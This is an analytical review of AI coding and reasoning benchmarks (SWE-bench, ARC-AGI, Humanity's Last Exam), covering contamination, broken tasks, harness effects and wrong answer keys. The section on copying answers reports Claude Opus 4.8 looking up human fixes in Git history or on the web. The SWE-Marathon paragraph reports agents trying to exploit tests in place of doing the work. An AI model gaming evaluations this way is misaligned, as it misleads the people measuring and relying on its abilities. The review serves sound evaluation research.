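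OpenAI published examples of contamination but no count of affected tasks, so readers can't work out how much contamination raised the scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of contamination. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of later ones. With so few successes, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

### The July 2026 audit of Pro

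In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

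One of the broken tasks comes from OpenLibrary, an online catalogue of books. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

Some flaws raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete patches pass. The agent-assisted review found this problem in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. Not counting these tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark has flaws that could cause a correct patch to fail. An outsider's audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of such flaws.

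If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 75%, but the best reported score was 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of the tasks that reviewers considered broken. The reviewers may have been too strict, or the models may have guessed what the tests required or had access to the answers.

### Copying the answer

The version-control system Git stores a project's history as a series of recorded changes called "commits". If the copy of the code given to a model includes commits made after the fault report, the model can look up the human repair with a simple command. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder.

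The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an investigation by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63% of the Pro tasks it solved, either in the Git history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The tasks with looked-up repairs had contributed about 55 points to the original score, but it fell by only 14. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the repair, although it may have remembered some of the repairs from training.

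A programmer who found an existing repair would be right to use it, so the fault lies largely in how the testers prepared the tasks. Some testers have since fixed this problem. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a new scientific AI model, describes changing Pro's official test environment so that agents could not read answers from the Git logs. Scores from before and after such changes are not comparable, even if developers report them under the same benchmark name.

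### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding models that compete on these leaderboards. The Decoder suggests that the company may have had a strategic reason to criticise Verified, because contamination can make rival models look better than they are. OpenAI also stood to gain from Pro's decline. In Artificial Analysis' index, its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, Codex rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

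In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing its overall findings without saying which tasks it judged broken. Outsiders therefore can't check the totals or recalculate scores on the sound tasks. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic mention signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own results but still report the scores.

The findings are still credible. Anyone can check the examples that OpenAI published from Verified, and the outside audit of Pro found flaws on a similar scale. OpenAI also had reasons not to publish the findings, since it had helped create Verified and had recommended Pro only a few months earlier.

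### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Even a sound test checks only what a program does. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment on how much these shortcomings matter. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

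The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the reported fault or broke other code.

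The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. The maintainers couldn't use their usual automatic checks, but they also excused the models from writing tests, which they would normally expect. METR stresses that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

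The experiment also shows that models with similar test scores can differ in usefulness. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially worse. The choice of judge also affects estimates of time horizon. METR's rough estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers, instead of the tests, decided what counted as a success.

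Long projects remain much harder than single repairs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 software tasks that are far longer than those in earlier benchmarks, and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the test instead of doing the work.

### From more code to more software

A patch that maintainers accept still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affected more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each programmer who adopted a tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, and compared the two afterwards.

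Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects that programmers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, the gap is still large, with 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

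Demirer and colleagues think that human work is the bottleneck. Someone still has to review the changes, merge them and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Let A be the amount of code and H the amount of human work at the next stage, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, output is

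Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. That limit would rise if AI tools did more of the reviewing and releasing, or produced code that needed less review.

The study is observational, so programmers may have adopted AI tools just as they were about to become busier. The matching reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The study also had no direct measure of software quality and no data on programs that companies build for internal use. A randomised trial by METR in early 2025 found that older AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The best models at the time solved 40% to 52% of Verified tasks.

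Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find the good ones, and it isn't yet clear from the data which explanation is right.

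## ARC-AGI: puzzles whose rules must be worked out

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three benchmarks of puzzles on coloured grids. The puzzles require no expert knowledge, unlike the tasks in GPQA and SWE-bench. The solver has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples or, in the newest version, by trying things out.

The ARC-AGI series began with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which François Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it and can use the same ability to learn other things, while a chess program may be unable to do anything else.

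Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. He also proposed a measure of how far a task goes beyond the practice for it, which he called generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the amount of information needed to write S from scratch, and H(S | T) is the amount needed if you already have T. GD is 0 if T also works on the test, and 1 if T is no help in writing S.

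The idea behind this figure shaped the design of Chollet's puzzles, though he did not calculate the figure for them. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, and the test puzzles are meant to be new to both the AI system and its developers. The aim was to test what training had not covered, so ARC-AGI should be less vulnerable than other benchmarks to changes in how developers train their systems.

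### A sample puzzle

In one of Chollet's puzzles, every input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape. Suppose that in the first example, the red shape moves down three rows. The solver might guess that red shapes always do this. But in the second example, the red shape moves five columns to the right. In both outputs it touches the blue shape, so the rule is probably that red moves towards blue until they touch. The solver then has to draw the output for a new input grid.

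This takes basic knowledge, for example that neighbouring cells of the same colour form an object and that an object keeps its shape when it moves. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only such "core knowledge", which also includes counting, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. Psychologists think people are born with much of it or acquire it very early.

Guessing doesn't help, because the solver has to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right. The median grid in the first version is 9 cells by 10, and each cell can have one of ten colours, which allows 10⁹⁰ different grids of that size.

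### Version 1: five years of low scores, then o3

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by automatically trying huge numbers of short programs. Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method reached only about 34%.

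In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark and a yearly competition. The first winners scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before answering.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored far higher. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview version scored 75.7% that December when it generated six answers per puzzle, and 87.5% when it generated 1,024 and used 172 times the computing power. A straight line through GPT-3's and GPT-4o's scores would have reached only 10% in 2028.

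Chollet, who wrote the post, saw this as a real change in what AI systems could do. He thought earlier language models stored millions of small routines and could fetch the one that fitted a request, but could not combine them into a new routine for an unfamiliar task. He believed o3 could do this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, although he admitted that outsiders could only speculate about how it worked.

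Two facts complicate the comparison with GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model, and it scored 53% at its medium setting, still about ten times GPT-4o's score.

### Version 2: several rules at once

ARC Prize had already released a second version in March 2025. Chollet and colleagues had found that entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of version 1's hidden puzzles, mostly through brute-force search. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and given out roughly 10,000 scores on them, so entrants could have gradually tuned their programs to those puzzles.

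Version 2 keeps the format but combines several rules in each puzzle. In one, the solver has to pick out the shapes in a grid and stack them at one side, either left or right depending on the colour of the outlines. In another, small rectangles with holes act as a key, and each rectangle's colour applies to every shape with the same number of holes.

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. This is why people often say that humans score 100%. Individuals do less well. Chollet and colleagues report that 66% of all attempts at a test grid succeeded.

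The released o3 scored 3.0% on version 2, where ARC Prize treats scores below 5% as noise. Within a year, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, reported a score of 84.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in a verified run in July 2026. The table compares five models that have scores on both versions. The last row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

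| Date | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | Chollet and colleagues |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | Vahdati and colleagues |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | Vahdati and colleagues |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | Vahdati and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | The Decoder |

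In the table, the drop in score from version 1 to version 2 depended heavily on how good the model was. The score fell by a factor of about 18 for o3, 1.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro and less than 1.1 for Opus 5. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that every type of system does two to three times worse on version 2, and they attribute this to a fundamental weakness in combining rules, but the table doesn't support such a steady ratio.

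### Version 3: games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with simple games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what these controls do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out how to move, how to deal with the guards and how the patrols behave. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

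The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 such games, of which only 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different in kind, so that practice on the public games is of limited use. In ARC Prize's tests, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level,

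level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves a good human player needed and a is the number the AI system needed. For h, ARC Prize takes the upper-median player among those who finished the level, for instance the third-best of five. A system that needs ten times as many moves as this player earns 1% for the level. One that beats the player can earn slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

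The same score can therefore have different causes. A system that finishes every level in twice as many moves as the human scores 25%. One that plays the first three of five levels as well as the human and then gets stuck scores 40%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 post by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score doesn't show how many games a model finished. The post also states that people reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

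| Date | Model | Score on version 3 | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Alberto |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Alberto |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Alberto |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

These are official scores on 55 of the non-public games. The first figure has been revised. At the launch in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and a best score of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize then compared AI systems with the second-best of ten human players, a harder standard than the upper-median player it uses now. The change of standard probably explains most of the difference, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%,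 so something else must have changed as well.

More recent results come from the yearly competition, which uses 55 other hidden games and has much stricter conditions. Entries run on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53% for its own system, which uses a small open model. The first two prize winners at an earlier stage of the competition had scored 1.21% and 0.87%. These figures show that progress has not been limited to the largest models, but they are not comparable with the official scores in the table.

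### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The first, the Standard harness, gives all models the same minimal set-up. A model can carry notes from one move to the next only by writing them in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol in July. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes and the record of moves. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves.

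The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps private reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier parts, which OpenAI calls "compaction". OpenAI uses both features in its own products, including ChatGPT.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
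| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses use maximum effort, their scores differ by about 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

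Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier official scores, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports, including TNW's by its own account, compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9% instead. The settings that helped Astra also raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's test on the public games. Those games are easier than the hidden ones, so the 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% either. But the increase suggests that official scores understated what some earlier models could do, and that part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% came from the harness.

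ARC Prize originally rejected harnesses for its official scores because a harness may contain its builders' understanding of the games instead of the model's. To demonstrate this risk, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also commissioned harnesses from researchers who had seen only three of the public games. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game is among the three the paper names, so the harness apparently did carry over to one of them.

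Chollet has since changed his position on which test setups are acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

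The Standard score is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter score is the better lower bound on what Astra can do. The latter is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize replies that a truly general AI should be able to cope with the Standard harness.

### Cost per task

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, under which a system is more intelligent if it needs fewer resources to learn the same thing. Reporting cost also became necessary with reasoning models, which can raise their scores by spending more on each answer.

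o3 is a good example. By ARC Prize's later price estimates, the run that scored 75.7% cost $26 per puzzle and the one that scored 87.5% cost $4,560, while a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. Chollet and colleagues give much higher estimates of $200 and $20,000. OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so all such figures depend on which other model's price one uses.

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, from o3's expensive run to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. They note that most of the drop came from generating fewer answers in parallel. Compared with o3's cheaper run, GPT-5.2 Pro only halved the cost, though it also scored 15 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 soon scored 93.0% at $1.88 per puzzle.

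In version 3, a higher score can come with a lower cost. In the Provider Adapter, Astra's run at maximum effort was cheaper than its run with no reasoning effort, possibly because better play takes fewer moves. The run that scored 99.9% still cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

### Did the tests measure general learning?

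AI systems have now mastered two versions of ARC-AGI and, with the right harness, a third. One reading is that the tests never measured general learning, and that developers found ways to do well on each of them without it. Another is that AI systems became better at learning new rules.

The sharp drop from version 1 to version 2 seems to support the first reading. If o3 had learned to work out new rules, why did it fail on slightly harder puzzles? But a harder test lowers scores even if it measures the same ability. The item response formula makes it possible to check whether one ability could explain both sets of scores. Let L be the log-odds of a score, ln(P / (1 − P)). The formula then reduces to L = a(θ − b), and if both versions measure the same ability θ,

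L₂ = (a₂ / a₁) L₁ + a₂(b₁ − b₂)

A straight line drawn through the scores of o3 and Claude Opus 5 predicts version 2 scores of 49%, 62% and 81% for the three models between them. Their actual scores were 54.2%, 68.8% and 84.6%, all within seven points of the predictions. The huge drop for o3 and the tiny one for Opus 5 are therefore roughly what one would expect if both versions measured the same ability and version 2 was simply harder. However, five models is a very small sample, and o3's 3.0% is an unreliable point to draw a line through. The calculation also can't show whether the ability is skill at learning new rules or familiarity with puzzles of this kind.

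ARC Prize itself suspects that familiarity played a large part. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones will be unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize writes in *ARC-AGI-3* that it believes this happened to the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Chollet had warned in 2019 against benchmark tasks for which developers can generate new data at will.

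The paper's evidence is too weak to support its conclusion. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the benchmark's standard colours, but the prompt contained only digits and no mention of ARC-AGI. The model had clearly been trained on ARC-AGI data, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public, but this doesn't show that anyone trained it on millions of imitations.

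Some very small systems also do surprisingly well. Vahdati and colleagues describe CompressARC, a program that solved 20% to 34% of version 1 puzzles with only 76,000 adjustable parameters, compared with billions in modern language models. CompressARC can only do grid puzzles, yet it scored several times as high as GPT-4o, so a good score isn't enough to show general intelligence. It may still be evidence of efficient learning within a narrow field, which is closer to what Chollet set out to measure. A correct grid also doesn't prove that the solver has a usable rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a system can apply the rule it inferred in several closely related ways.

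Version 3 is better evidence of real improvement because its hidden games differ in kind from the public ones and the system gets no examples to imitate. Astra's notes also show some of the learning. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

Even so, developers have known the format since ARC Prize released a preview in 2025, and could have trained on similar games. The Decoder describes a check on this by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private collection of interactive puzzles called Witness. Claude Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on version 3. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks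 this fits training on a particular genre of puzzle. Witness is one person's test, and the results are for Opus 5, not Astra.

Later models are better at learning rules than GPT-4o, at least in abstract puzzles. GPT-4o could not solve ARC-AGI puzzles even though many were public, whereas later models solve hidden ones, including games in a new format. But the scores don't show how far the improvement extends, and the Witness results suggest that it is smaller outside the benchmark.

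The low scores were a worse guide to the future than the high ones. GPT-4o's 5% in 2024, o3's 3.0% in 2025 and Opus 4.6's 0.50% in 2026 were accurate measurements of those models in those conditions, but in each case another model scored above 60% within a year. Alberto's post did better by extending the recent trend, suggesting in July 2026 that version 3 would be saturated by the end of the year. Two months later, Astra had saturated it with one of the two harnesses.

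### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people, needing many more moves even after they could win. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

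ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI. When it launched version 3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and it considers the games too limited. Their rules never change, their outcomes don't depend on chance, and each has a fixed goal, none of which is true of most real-world work. Chollet took the same position on o3 in 2024, noting that it still failed some very easy puzzles. His criterion for AGI is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

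ARC Prize treats low scores as evidence that AGI is far away but doesn't treat high scores as evidence that it is here. This is consistent if solving such puzzles is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Chollet hoped for more in 2019, when he suggested that a system with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this highly speculative, and listed among the benchmark's weaknesses that nobody had established whether its scores predict anything outside the test. By March 2026, when the best models had nearly mastered the first two versions, *ARC-AGI-3* made the narrower claim that reasoning models could automate work in fields where they already had enough knowledge and a computer could check the answers exactly.

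## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older test covering many subjects. Like GPQA, it consists of expert-written questions with short answers that a computer can mark. But its makers accepted only questions that the best AI models of the time got wrong. This rule lowered the first scores and made it easier for questions with wrong answer keys to get in.

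### How the makers built the exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published the fullest account of the exam in *Nature* in January, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

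One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the body, near the attachment of a tail muscle. Another asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, far more than any other subject.

About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number or a name. Around 14% include an image. A language model compares each answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal instead of a fraction.

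Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 if it had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve these and narrowed them down to 6,000, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

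The makers also kept some questions private. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. But the *Nature* paper reports no scores on the private set, so readers can't yet make this comparison.

### What the filter does to the scores

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions, and an exam keeps only the questions it fails. It fails about 800, so its score on the exam is 0%. If it tries those 800 again, it will solve about 160 and score about 20% with no gain in ability, because the exam kept some questions that it failed by bad luck.

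A real model finds some questions easier than others. Suppose its chance is 40% on half of the 1,000 questions and zero on the other half. The filter then removes about 200 of the easier questions and none of the harder ones. On a second attempt, the model solves 120 of the remaining 800 and scores 15%. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a question, its expected score on the second attempt is

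E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = p̄ − Var(p) / (1 − p̄)

E is the average over all the submitted questions, p̄ is the average chance, and Var(p), the variance of p, measures how much the chance differs between questions. If every p is either 0 or 1, luck plays no part and the second score is also 0%.

The filter also favours models that weren't used in the filtering. Suppose two models can each answer 20% of the candidate questions, and the questions one gets right are unrelated to the questions the other gets right. On an exam made only of questions the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second about 20%, although they are equally able.

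Early results suggest both effects were fairly small. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if o1 failed it, yet o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam. The makers attribute such scores to chance variation in the models' answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from about the same time that wasn't used to filter questions, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. The filter can therefore explain why the first scores were so close to zero, but probably not a later rise to 25% or 40%.

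The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design" and warns against reading much into small changes near zero. Yet its abstract presents the same scores as evidence of a marked gap between AI models and human experts. The scores are weak evidence of that gap, because an exam made only of questions that a group of models failed will show one however much those models know.

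### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Many results cover only the questions without images, because some models can't read images, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with scores on the whole exam. The most recent ones in the table come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which averaged five attempts per question. Zhai, Wang and colleagues work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, mostly on or alongside its Qwen models.

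| Date | Model | Questions | Score | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | All | 2.7% | *Nature* paper |
| Early 2025 | o1 | All | 8.0% | *Nature* paper |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Text-only | 13.4% | Phan and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | All | 25.3% | *Nature* paper |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Text-only | 33.4% | Zhai and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Text-only | 39.0% | Zhai and colleagues |
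| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text-only | 40.4% | Zhai and colleagues |

The best text-only score in the table roughly tripled in about a year, from 13.4% to 40.4%.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had expected faster progress. In the original preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*, they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, was about ten points short of that mark on the text-only questions. On ARC-AGI, by contrast, people had expected too little progress because scores were low.

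Scores with tools should be compared separately from scores without them, because a model with web search may find the relevant fact, or even the exam question and its answer, which are both public. The exam's makers tried to remove questions that were easy to look up. They flagged any question that a model answered correctly only with search, then checked those by hand. They used small or early search models, so a better search agent may still find answers that those models missed.

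The *Nature* paper groups the answers of six reasoning models by length. Accuracy rises with each doubling of length up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then falls. The paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget isn't always better. But answer length was left to the models, and the longest answers may be to the questions that are hardest for them. Testing whether the extra reasoning itself lowers accuracy would require giving the same model different budgets for the same questions.

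### Wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key easily passes the filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. The filter can therefore turn a small error rate into a large one. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, or about 16%. This calculation is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

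The human review wasn't designed to catch all these errors. According to the preprint, reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The makers later had students from leading US universities solve a sample of questions in full, and discussed any disagreements with the authors and other auditors. They used the results to improve the exam, then repeated the process on a new sample. They finally estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, but 300 according to the preprint. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points.

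FutureHouse, the AI-for-biology non-profit where Andrew White works, found a higher error rate in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, checked set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*.

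Using several reviewers per question, the makers estimate that about 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health are disputed. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. They say a single reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the answer, and that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which the literature may not record. They also say some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

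These are good reasons not to count every disputed answer as wrong. But the *Nature* paper also describes the answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer that depends on its author's unpublished experience isn't easy for anyone else to verify, even if it is correct.

Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several AI models tried each question eight times. Staff experts then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the staff experts approved final versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because experts disagreed or the question needed more specialised knowledge.

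The 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain don't all have errors that affect scores. Some of the 1,143 revised questions needed only a corrected explanation, and many of the uncertain ones may be sound. The models' results allow a better estimate of how many do. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points on questions where the repairs changed the wording or the answer key, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that questions with such changes make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for two more.

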